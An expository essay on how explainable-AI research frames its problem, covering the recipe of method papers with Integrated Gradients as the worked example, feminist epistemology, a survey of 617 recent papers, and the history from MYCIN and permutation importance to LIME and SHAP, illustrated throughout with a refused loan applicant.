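# How Machine-Learning Explanation Research Defines Its Problem

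## The usual plan of a paper that proposes an explanation method

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. Engineers pick its general form, such as a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of past cases. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model applies. Researchers who work on explanation, also called explainable AI or interpretability, look for ways to tell people why a model gives the outputs it gives. Much of their work appears at a few large conferences, where most of their papers propose a new way of producing explanations. These papers are much alike, and some critics think the similarity hides a decision about what counts as an explanation, and for whom.

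Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model uses her income, debts, missed payments and length of credit history to estimate that she has a 70% chance of defaulting, and the bank refuses her. She is a decision subject, the person a model's decision is about, and she would like to know why she was refused. The loan officer who has to tell her, the data scientist who maintains the model, and a regulator who suspects the bank of discriminating might also want an explanation, but the four of them do not all want to know the same thing.

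People often call a model like this a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term for a model that is either too complicated for a human to understand or proprietary. The bank's model could be both. The difference matters to the applicant because a court could order a company to disclose a secret formula, but disclosure wouldn't make a network of ten million numbers understandable.

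Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants high-stakes decisions to use models that people can read from the start, and warns that explaining black boxes afterwards is likely to keep bad practices going. A readable loan model might be a short table that assigns points for each missed payment and for a thin credit history. A total above a set limit would mean refusal, and applicants could add up the points themselves.

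The other response leaves the black box in place and adds an explanation method, a procedure that takes a trained model, and usually one of its outputs, and returns something meant to explain the model or that output. Such an explanation is called post-hoc because it is produced after training, for a model that was not built to be readable. A popular kind is feature attribution, also called feature importance, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. Suppose the bank's model puts an average applicant's risk at 10% and the refused woman's at 70%. A feature attribution divides the 60-point difference among her features: 30 for her debts, 25 for the missed payments, 10 for the short credit history, and minus 5 for her income, which lowers her predicted risk.

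### The template

Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, examined this family of methods with tools from feminist philosophy. (Hancox-Li worked at Capital One, which is itself a lender; Kumar was at the University of Utah.) A large proportion of work on explanation, they wrote, follows one template:

1. Propose a new method for generating explanations of black-box models.
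2. Show that the method has certain desirable properties. Often the authors state these as axioms, mathematical properties that they require of an explanation method, and prove that theirs has them. Sometimes they run computational experiments instead. Rarely do they ask how the properties would go down with different audiences in different social settings.
3. Apply the method to one or more datasets, explain a model's predictions on them, and confirm that the explanations "make sense."

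Evaluation typically stops there. Researchers occasionally add a user study, but according to Hancox-Li and Kumar, the test subjects are often told little or nothing about why the model is making predictions or what the explanation would be for.

Hancox-Li and Kumar cite four papers to support their "large proportion" but did not do a count. The four papers introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, all feature attribution methods, and appeared between 2015 and 2017. They are decent evidence about an influential family of methods, but not much evidence about the whole field.

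Their list also starts with the method, but papers of this sort open with a motivation, which belongs at the front of the list. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls from a workshop he helped organise in 2023 that authors at the time commonly justified their methods by "high-stakes critical applications" or by users' trust, but that he and his co-organisers saw very few real demonstrations. The full plan is then motivation, method, demonstrated properties, trial on datasets, and sometimes a user study. Hancox-Li and Kumar call such a plan a "recipe".

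Hancox-Li and Kumar infer from the existence of this recipe that researchers presumably share some understanding of what the problem is and what would count as solving it. That understanding is a problem definition, a choice, stated or not, of what to explain, to whom, for what purpose and by what measure of success. They find this definition limited because it largely leaves out social context, meaning the people, institutions, purposes, rules and power relations around a model's use. The exception is the user study, which most authors skip. In the loan case, the recipe includes the model, the woman's data and the list of numbers, but it has no fixed place for what the loan officer tells her, for an appeals procedure, or for the question of whether she could do anything about her debts. They argue that asking why the problem should be limited in this way opens up new research projects.

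### Integrated Gradients, step by step

One of their four examples of this plan is *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method for neural networks.

**Motivation.** "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" aims to show how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, mainly so that engineers can improve the network. It also suggests other uses. A network that predicts an illness from a scan could show the doctor which part of the scan led to its recommendation, and developers could extract rules from a trained network and put them into a simpler system.

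**Problem.** Half a page in, the paper defines the problem formally. A function *F* represents the network and returns a number between 0 and 1, and an input *x* with *n* features is compared with a baseline input *x′*. An attribution is a list of *n* numbers, each of them the "contribution" of one feature to the prediction. The definition does not specify what a contribution is, so the axioms have to. Sundararajan and colleagues say they turned to axioms because they could not find a trustworthy experiment. One existing test alters the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls, but the score may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. When an explanation looks wrong, either the model or the explanation method may be at fault, and they could not think of an experiment that would show which.

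**Method.** A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. Taken only at the applicant's own data it can mislead. If the estimated risk levels off after six missed payments and she has missed eight, one payment more or less makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though missed payments sank her application. Integrated Gradients avoids this by moving in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adding up the gradients on the way:

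$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 points, so the method takes little computation. Choosing the baseline takes more thought. For pictures, Sundararajan and colleagues use a completely black image to represent the absence of anything to recognise. A loan form has no obvious equivalent. Zero income with zero debt is hardly neutral, and comparing the woman with the average applicant will generally give different numbers from comparing her with the last person the bank approved.

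**Properties.** The argument rests mainly on two axioms. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero share. Two networks that give the same output for every input must also get the same attributions. According to the paper, every attribution method "must satisfy" both axioms, and most earlier methods break one or the other. The paper's own method also satisfies completeness, which means the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, as the loan numbers above did. To motivate this property, the paper mentions a model that estimates insurance premiums from people's credit features. This example is the closest the paper comes to discussing someone like the refused applicant, and it includes such people only as a source of data.

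They then prove that, within a certain class of methods, Integrated Gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they supply four new sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods. The new axioms repair the mathematics, but they don't answer Hancox-Li and Kumar's complaint that authors call a property "desirable" without saying to whom or for what purpose.

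A paper that proposes an explanation method usually tries it on datasets. Sundararajan and colleagues applied theirs to five networks, one each for recognising objects in photographs, grading diabetic eye disease, classifying questions, translating English into German, and predicting whether a molecule is active against a given target such as a protein. In the translation example, the German "und" gets most of its attribution from the English "and", and they observe that the results "make intuitive sense". On a photograph of a retina, they marked the lesions visible to a human and confirmed that the attributions point to them.

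Agreement of this kind is evidence of plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. It is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model actually does. Relying on it also seems inconsistent with the paper's own case for axioms, which is that nobody can tell whether a strange-looking attribution comes from a bad model or a bad method. If so, a sensible-looking attribution does not prove much either.

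The chemistry network provided better evidence, because the attributions led the researchers to a fault that anyone could verify without relying on the attributions. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they had bonds to different neighbours, which should not happen. The researchers examined the network's architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically. Attributions also revealed a smaller fault in the question classifier, which treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

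**User study.** Sundararajan and colleagues say retina specialists may use the attributions to build trust in the network or to decide borderline cases, but they report no study with specialists or any other users. They also concede in their conclusion that the method does not address how features interact or what logic the network uses. Interactions could matter most to the loan applicant. Her debts may count against her only because her income is modest, and a list that gives each feature a separate share has no entry for the combination.

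It is still a good paper about a clearly stated problem, and the chemistry case shows that a solution helps the person building the network. But the paper opens with doctors and recommendations, then solves a problem about functions and vectors, and never checks whether a doctor is better off. Hancox-Li and Kumar do not call such methods useless either. They argue that an explanation suited to a data scientist who is improving a model may do little for a customer the model has turned down, for example if the top-ranked features are ones she cannot change. The woman in the loan case cannot make her credit history longer by next month.

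### Knowledge from somewhere

Hancox-Li and Kumar take their way of questioning boundaries from feminist epistemology, which studies how gender and other social positions affect what people know and whom others believe. Its central concept is situated knowledge, which is knowledge that reflects the knower's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* illustrates the idea with a lock. A thief sees the lock as a frustrating obstacle, its owner sees it as a source of security, and neither is wrong. Similarly, a data scientist may see a credit score as a quantity to make more accurate, while an applicant may see it as an obstacle to getting a loan, so they would ask for different explanations of it.

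The phrase "situated knowledges" comes from the historian of science Donna Haraway. Her paper *Situated Knowledges* (1988) attacked the pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere", which she called the god trick. She argued that all knowledge comes from some position, and that people become more objective by being answerable for theirs. She applied this to the things scientists study as well. "Objects are boundary projects," she wrote, meaning that people draw the outlines of objects in the course of their work rather than finding them already drawn, and that the outlines can move. She had biological bodies in mind, and Hancox-Li and Kumar extend the idea to explanations. An explanation of the refusal could be a list of four numbers, which is the form researchers have chosen when they write down the definition of an attribution. It could also be an exchange in which the applicant asks what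 would have happened with half the debt, gets an answer, and disputes the record of one missed payment.

Haraway also rejected relativism. She called it a second god trick, because someone who declares all positions equal is also claiming to stand nowhere and also escapes responsibility. The goal, she wrote, is "better accounts of the world". Hancox-Li and Kumar likewise hold that some views are less false than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that feminist epistemologists do not claim that simple facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 depend on the knower's gender. In the loan case, what is true for everyone is fairly easy to separate from what a particular person needs. It is a theorem that the attributions of Integrated Gradients add up to the right total, and it holds for the bank and the applicant alike, but no theorem can settle whether the applicant needs numbers that add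 up.

Hancox-Li and Kumar also draw on a stronger, more contestable claim from the same literature, that the people with the least power can have the better view of a system, so researchers should seek out the groups whom algorithms marginalise. The philosopher Helen Longino objects that theories of this type cannot decide which standpoints to privilege without circular reasoning, and Haraway herself warned against romanticising the view from below. The criticism of the recipe requires only the weaker claims that people in different positions need different things from an explanation, and that a paper that names no position has probably adopted one anyway.

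### What 617 later papers contain

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, provide a large count that helps show how well the recipe describes the field. They looked at papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They searched the abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns, then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check that each paper mainly claims to study the explainability of models. That gave them 617 papers. They then used the same model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims to do.

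| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new explanation or interpretability method as its main contribution | 77% |
| A concrete downstream use, demonstrated or discussed | 76% |
| A comparison with existing methods | 74% |
| Experiments that test faithfulness | 56% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% |
| A formal mathematical definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
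| A user study with real people | 11% |

The percentages are averages over six conference editions, ending with ICLR 2025, and vary little between editions. To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen paper-and-question pairs by hand and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A 12% error rate would be as large as the two 11% figures, so it is safer to read them as "few" than as "one in nine". Errors on that scale would not explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

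The questions concern what papers claim, and Moshkovitz and colleagues say they did not use the language model to judge merit. This matters most for the 76%, which is weaker evidence of a field connected to practice than it first appears. The question counted debugging a model, improving its performance and spotting spurious correlations as downstream impact. A team could qualify by using explanations to raise a loan-default model's accuracy on a public dataset, without involving a bank, a loan officer or an applicant.

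The count supports Hancox-Li and Kumar's claims that most papers propose new methods and few include user studies. Their account of axioms looks dated. They wrote that authors "often" define the desirable properties by axioms and "sometimes" turn to experiments, but in the later papers experiments on faithfulness are common and formal definitions are rare. Definitions were even rarer in 2025 explainability papers from two neighbouring conferences, assessed with the same questions: none at CVPR (computer vision) and about 4% at ACL (language processing) had them.

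The survey did not ask about axioms, so the inference needs some care. It asked whether a paper formally defines explainability or interpretability, and authors can prove that a method satisfies an axiom without defining either. Other answers support the inference, though. Only about 20% of the papers claim to be mainly theoretical, and when Moshkovitz and colleagues looked more closely, they found that the theory typically concerned side issues. Feature attribution, the subject of all four papers behind the 2021 template, accounts for 18% of the papers. Concept-based explanations, which describe how a model works in terms of ideas that people recognise, have overtaken it at 31%. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, accounts for 19%, and the categories overlap somewhat. Integrated Gradients is therefore a poor guide to the typical recent paper, which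 proposes a new method, compares it with others and, somewhat more often than not, tests its faithfulness by experiment.

The template's opening step, which is about explaining black-box models, also fits less well than it did. Only a quarter of the 617 papers are presented as mainly about post-hoc explanation, while half are presented as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, the kind Rudin recommends. The 77% therefore includes many proposals for readable models, and the template's other conventions evidently do not depend on having a black box to explain.

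The shortage of formal problem definitions makes assumptions about explanations harder to dispute. Hancox-Li and Kumar worried that axioms pass off a choice of values as mathematics, but an axiom is at least written down. A reader who doubts that a refused applicant needs shares that add up can find that requirement in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper and dispute it. When a paper states no requirement, the reader has to infer from the choice of test what counted as an explanation.

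## How the plan took shape, from expert systems to SHAP

Explanation research is older than the models it now deals with. In the 1970s, a Stanford University group built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules based on what specialists have written down of their knowledge. Doctors typed in answers to the program's questions and might reasonably wonder what the questions were for.

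### The doctor at the keyboard

MYCIN's ability to explain itself began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the rule the program was working on, in programming code. The group realised that a doctor who saw the same rule in English would understand at least part of why the program was asking a question, so they wrote a translator. Their colleague Randy Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a HOW command.

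*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) shows both commands, WHY and HOW, in use. MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists what it has already established, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level and brings up the reason the category matters. HOW goes back down to the evidence. When the doctor asks how the program got the result of a laboratory stain, it prints "You said so", meaning that the doctor had entered the result.

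These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the program printed the rules it was running. They were meant for the doctor, who would have to act on the advice and take responsibility for it. The patient, whose position resembles that of the woman refused a loan, had no access to the program. The Stanford group later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

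MYCIN's builders were frank about its problems. The program could not follow a dialogue, so doctors had to spell out every question in full, and even a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the doctor already knew. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) describes more problems that appeared when the group tried to teach medical students with the same rules. One rule forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained neither fact and could only repeat the rule. Nor could it give a medical reason for asking about alcoholism before steroids, since the order of questions often depended only on the order in which somebody had entered the rules.

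Clancey once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". Much later, he thought a more accurate label would have named the three doctors whose knowledge the group had tried to represent.

At MIT, William Swartout had similar trouble with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) reports that in the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure, which its explanation routines could answer by translating the code into English. Others wanted a justification. When one asked why the dose should go down temporarily, Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Others did not understand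 the program's questions. For example, it was unclear to them whether kidney function that was poor but not getting worse counted as "stable".

The program could not justify its advice because its programmers had relied on medical reasons when writing it but had not included those reasons in the program. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. His remedy, XPLAIN, generated the advice program from medical facts and principles and recorded how each piece of code came about. He did not try to solve the confusion over terms. The trials were informal and he did not formally analyze them, but they show that a complete and accurate account of what a program did can leave a user's question unanswered. Swartout also let users' questions shape the problem before he designed a method.

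### Shuffling a column

A learned model has no hand-written rules to print. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman urged his profession to use such models anyway. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers, by his estimate 98% of the profession, assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, then estimate the weights and interpret them. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases.

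Breiman objected to data modelling because its conclusions describe the model, and they may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly. He also noted that very different models can fit equally well. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the equations have nearly the same error but differ on which variables matter. He preferred random forests, which combine the votes of many randomly varied decision trees on each case. He gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

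Breiman got information out of a forest by measuring each variable's importance through permutation, or shuffling. Suppose the bank tests its loan model on 1,000 past loans and it gets 150 wrong.

1. Take one feature, such as missed payments, and shuffle its column, so that each borrower gets some other borrower's number. Leave everything else alone.
2. Run the same model on the altered records without retraining it.
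3. Count the mistakes again. If there are now 230, missed payments account for 80 extra mistakes, an importance of 8 percentage points.
4. Restore the column and repeat with the next feature.

In symbols, with *L* for the size of the error on a case, *f* for the model and *π* for the shuffle, the importance of feature *j* is

$$VI_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

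Here *yᵢ* is the true outcome of case *i*, and the first term uses the record with its *j*-th value replaced. The result describes the model's behaviour over a whole set of borrowers, so the refused woman cannot learn from it which of her features counted against her.

Breiman's main demonstration used records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables each. Predicting that everyone would survive gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard data model, reduced this to 17.4% and identified variables 7 and 11 as important. The forest reduced it to 12.3%, and shuffling identified variables 12 and 17 as important. A forest using either of those two variables alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better because they were highly correlated. Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the process behind the data.

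According to Hancox-Li and Kumar, statisticians had usually measured importance to select features. They wanted to discard variables that contributed little and keep a simpler model that was more likely to describe something real. Breiman did not want to discard any, since random forests do well with thousands of variables. Shuffling a variable's values therefore simulates removing it, although nobody intends to remove it, and the score describes the model as it stands.

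Shuffling a variable's values and deleting the variable can lead to different conclusions about its importance. In his rejoinder to critics, Breiman wrote that a variable might count as important if deleting it seriously hurts accuracy. By that standard neither variable 12 nor variable 17 is important, since each can replace the other, yet both count as important when shuffled. Breiman saw this discrepancy as an advantage of shuffling. He also admitted that importance still had no satisfactory theoretical definition, even though people could already compute it, and that the problem "begs for research".

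### The replies from Stanford and from credit scoring

The journal printed Breiman's article with comments. Brad Efron of Stanford asked in what sense variables 12, 17 or 19 were "important". When he repeatedly resampled the hepatitis data, 12 or 17 came up as important 60% of the time, and variable 19 came up almost as often, at 59%. He thought prediction alone was only occasionally enough. The post office needs only a method that reads addresses correctly, but the doctor who first studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease. Twenty years later, the statistician Robert Kass still objected, in *The Two Cultures*, that Breiman had made prediction primary and explanation secondary.

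Bruce Hoadley's comment deserves more attention than it usually gets, because he worked at Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company. His clients insisted on models they could read, and sometimes the company could not use a model until lawyers and regulators had approved it. He did not accept that a readable model had to be less accurate. On one dataset, his "Fat Scorecard", a points table with 27 characteristics, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 adjustable weights. He did not claim that this would happen on every dataset, and he was describing his employer's products. Still, lending is a common example of why black boxes need explaining, and Hoadley, who worked in the industry, reported in 2001 that lenders could often do without them.

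Hoadley also doubted that importance was measurable. Shuffling might show that income matters greatly in one model, even though an equally accurate model could be built from other information without it. The score therefore describes a particular model and is not a fact about borrowers.

Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac was an exception. He described a money-management firm that picked stocks with large neural networks. To explain the networks to clients, the firm fitted simple decision trees to their inputs and outputs and showed clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" his informant said. The trees were what would now be called post-hoc explanations, and their purpose was to reassure. Breiman added that in stock prediction and credit rating, accuracy comes first and interpretability "can be finessed". Hancox-Li and Kumar quote that remark directly after a line from his main article, that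 the goal is accurate information rather than interpretability, as if the two were one statement. But in the article he was arguing that complex models can teach doctors more about a disease, which is a more serious position than keeping clients happy.

Hancox-Li and Kumar think Efron's and Hoadley's replies showed a direction the field could have taken, and suspect that Breiman's stature helped prevent it. Their suspicion is hard to test. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, offer a simpler explanation of why shuffling caught on. Shuffling takes little computation, works on any model, has no settings to adjust, gives stable results, and is immediately clear to people in applied fields.

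Hooker and Mentch object that shuffling a feature's values creates records unlike any the model has learned from. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men, and the resulting score depends on what the model predicts for them. To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from their own formula, so they knew each feature's true weight. Five of the ten features had equal weight. When all the features were independent, random forests and neural networks ranked those five equally. When two of the five were strongly correlated, both kinds of model ranked that pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true weight was 20% larger. Linear models fitted to the same data kept the correct order, because they extend sensibly into regions without data.

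Hooker and Mentch recommend remedies such as removing the feature and retraining, or shuffling it only among otherwise similar cases. These take more work than the original method, which may be why warnings about correlated features published since at least 2007 had not noticeably reduced its use. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) still finds shuffling widespread. Its examples of "impossible data" include retired children and people who finished school before they were born.

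### A number for every prediction

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), explains one prediction at a time. For the refused applicant, it would generate many altered versions of her record and have the bank's model score each one. It would then fit a weighted sum to the scores, counting the versions closest to her real record most heavily, and present the sum's weights as the explanation. The money managers had used their trees in much the same way, but to explain the whole model at once.

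In 2017, Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* presented SHAP, which divides a prediction among its features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The paper showed that several existing methods, including LIME, fit a common scheme. SHAP, which gives people reasons for individual decisions, has to estimate what the model would predict without knowing a feature. Its common versions do this with Breiman's shortcut, filling in values from other people's records, so *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* counts SHAP among the permutation-based measures.

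DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals on explainable AI in 2016. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that people generally trace the abbreviation XAI to DARPA's programme. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and authors began to cite it as a reason for their methods, although what it requires is disputed. Hancox-Li and Kumar cite the regulation on their first page.

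DARPA insisted on user studies. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that its teams ran studies with about 12,700 participants. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions without explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to be useful, and the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. The program showed that researchers could test explanations on people at scale, given enough money and a sponsor who required it. But most of the participants were online workers rather than the analysts or operators a defence agency presumably had in mind.

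### Explanations in a package

Most data scientists encountered these methods as free software. With a few lines of code, a user of the SHAP package can pass it a trained model and some data and get a coloured chart of feature importances. The same code works for loans, tumours or house prices. Hancox-Li and Kumar point out that hiding the details behind a simple interface is normally good programming practice. With explanations, it also hides choices that researchers still dispute, such as whether to keep correlated features together when filling in missing values.

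In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) examined what users do with such charts. They watched 11 data scientists work with one of two tools and then surveyed 197 more. One tool was the SHAP package. The other displayed a generalized additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, such as changing the age of some high earners to the average, 38, as a careless analyst might do to fill gaps. This produced a suspicious jump in the effect of age at exactly 38. One participant noticed the jump and decided that it made sense.

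Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted them anyway. According to Hancox-Li and Kumar, some data scientists became confident enough to want to deploy a model too early. One of the two tools displayed a readable model, which suggests that readable models may not solve the problem by themselves. The participants had technical training and were doing the kind of debugging for which Sundararajan and colleagues had mainly recommended attributions, so a loan officer would probably do no better with the same chart.

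Researchers in the field had anticipated difficulties. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers regularly called their models interpretable without defining the word. They wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, fairness and the discovery of causes, and he doubted that one property could serve them all. He was also wary of post-hoc explanations, because a method tuned to satisfy people's subjective demands may produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

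In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) attributed the problem to researchers building explanations for themselves. They warned of "inmates running the asylum", a phrase borrowed from a book on bad software. As evidence, they took the 23 papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, to which they were submitting their own paper. They set aside one survey of psychology and judged 17 of the remaining 22 to be on topic. Only one of the 17 had an algorithm derived from social-science research on how people explain things. Three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test, and four of the other 14 included evaluations that used data on human behaviour.

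Miller and colleagues called this a light scan and did not claim it was comprehensive. Four out of 14 is a higher rate than the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found in conference papers from 2023 and 2024, but a reading list is a different kind of sample, and 14 papers are too few to show a decline. Miller and colleagues wanted methods to start from what psychologists and philosophers already knew, and did not ask for a human experiment in every paper. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. They ask, for instance, why the bank refused this woman when it approved her neighbour. They expect one or two causes rather than all of them. They also expect a conversation, and a bar chart of feature importances gives them no way to ask follow-up questions. In 1977 Scott and colleagues had already wanted a program to explain why it had not reached a given conclusion,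 and by 1984 the MYCIN group had listed the lack of dialogue among its failures.

Despite the earlier warnings, Martens and colleagues were still using the asylum phrase in 2025, and still found that researchers paid more attention to algorithms than to the people who would receive the explanations. They also separate two questions that a refused applicant might ask: why the system denied her credit, and why she is not creditworthy. An importance score can at most help answer the first, but she may well take it as an answer to the second.

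## The opening pages: from a social need to a technical task

An explanation paper may open with a woman who wants to know why a bank turned her down and, a page later, set a computer the task of assigning a number to each input. In between, the paper restates her question several times, and each restatement omits part of it.

| The question | What this version drops |
|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse me? | Nothing yet |
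| Why did the model put my risk at 70%? | The risk at which the bank stops lending, the loan officer's part in the decision, and any mistake in the record of her missed payments |
| Which of my features raised the estimate? | How the model came to treat those features as it does, and why the bank chose to predict default at all |
| How much did each feature add, compared with a baseline? | Features that matter only in combination, and the neighbour she has in mind, unless he happens to be the baseline |
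| Given *F*, *x* and *x′*, what are the *n* attributions? | Who is asking, what she wants the answer for, and which features she could change |

Sundararajan and colleagues solved the last version of the problem. It applies as well to a photograph of a retina as to a loan, and researchers can prove theorems about it. But the first restatement leaves out something important to the applicant, which is the bank's limit. If the bank refuses everyone above 40%, that limit is as much a reason for the refusal as her debts are. If the limit were 75%, she would get the loan with the same model and the same debts, and no attribution would show this.

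### How a good lead became a credit score above 500

Companies restate questions in much the same way when they build models. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a negotiated translation from a broad goal into a question that the available data can answer. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company for six months in 2017, and the fieldwork there produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

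Their main case happens to be about lending. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The goal then changed as follows:

1. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought of the person's salary, others of whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the purchase.
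2. Dealers have different rules for approving people, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to say yes.
3. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team fell back on credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads, and hoped to predict the rest.
4. The scores came as ranges, and different suppliers drew the ranges differently. Market analysis and trade wisdom suggested that a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team reduced the ranges to two classes, above 500 and below.

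Too many people scored between 476 and 525, on both sides of the line. At best, the data scientist's models did slightly better than a coin flip. Better data was for sale, but he would have had to buy it to find out whether it would help, and the company halted the project two months later. A business analyst later blamed the difficulty of telling people with low scores apart. The analyst was explaining why the team had failed at step 4, but the manager had asked for something else.

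The choice between steps 2 and 4 also affected the borrowers. Matching would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have copied the dealers' existing prejudices. The 500 rule might have introduced dealers to people they used to overlook, while cutting off everyone below 500. Passi and Barocas do not think it obvious which is fairer, and the staff never explicitly debated the question. Cost and the available data shaped the problem far more than moral commitments did. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) likewise describes data scientists who often have to repurpose the data they have.

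Passi and Barocas observed a company rather than a research group, so applying their account to explanation papers takes some inference, but the constraints look similar. A researcher designing an attribution method has a trained model, a public dataset and gradients she can compute quickly. For a lending model, she probably does not have the bank's lending policy, its file of appeals, or a refused applicant to talk to, so a question about inputs and outputs is the one she can answer by the conference deadline.

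### How firmly papers tie a need to a method

In *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020) reviewed 64 papers and found authors citing trust, legal compliance, social responsibility, accountability, reducing bias, and checking models as reasons for explanation. They had excluded technical papers that did not discuss the need for explanation, so their review cannot show how often authors omit the subject. Even in the papers they kept, few of the technical proposals took the social side into account.

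The best-known measurement of the link between need and contribution covers machine learning in general. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and rated how well the authors connected their project to a need in society:

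- 68% did not mention a societal need.
- 17% stated one but did not justify the connection.
- 11% justified it somewhat.
- 4% justified it rigorously.

To get the top rating, a paper only needed the level of detail that authors normally give to technical implications, whether or not the raters found it convincing. Ninety-eight of the papers did not mention harms, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it. The 98 included work on face-swapping and on identifying people in images. Authors who brought up real-world uses mostly did so in the introduction and rarely came back to them.

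Two raters independently assessed 40% of the papers and agreed substantially on both scales. But the percentages do not describe the average paper, because Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose highly cited papers for their influence on the field. The newest paper in the sample dates from 2019. Explanation papers also probably fail in a different way from most of the sample. A paper that opens with high-stakes decisions and then spends its remaining pages on gradients has mentioned a societal need, so it belongs with the 17%.

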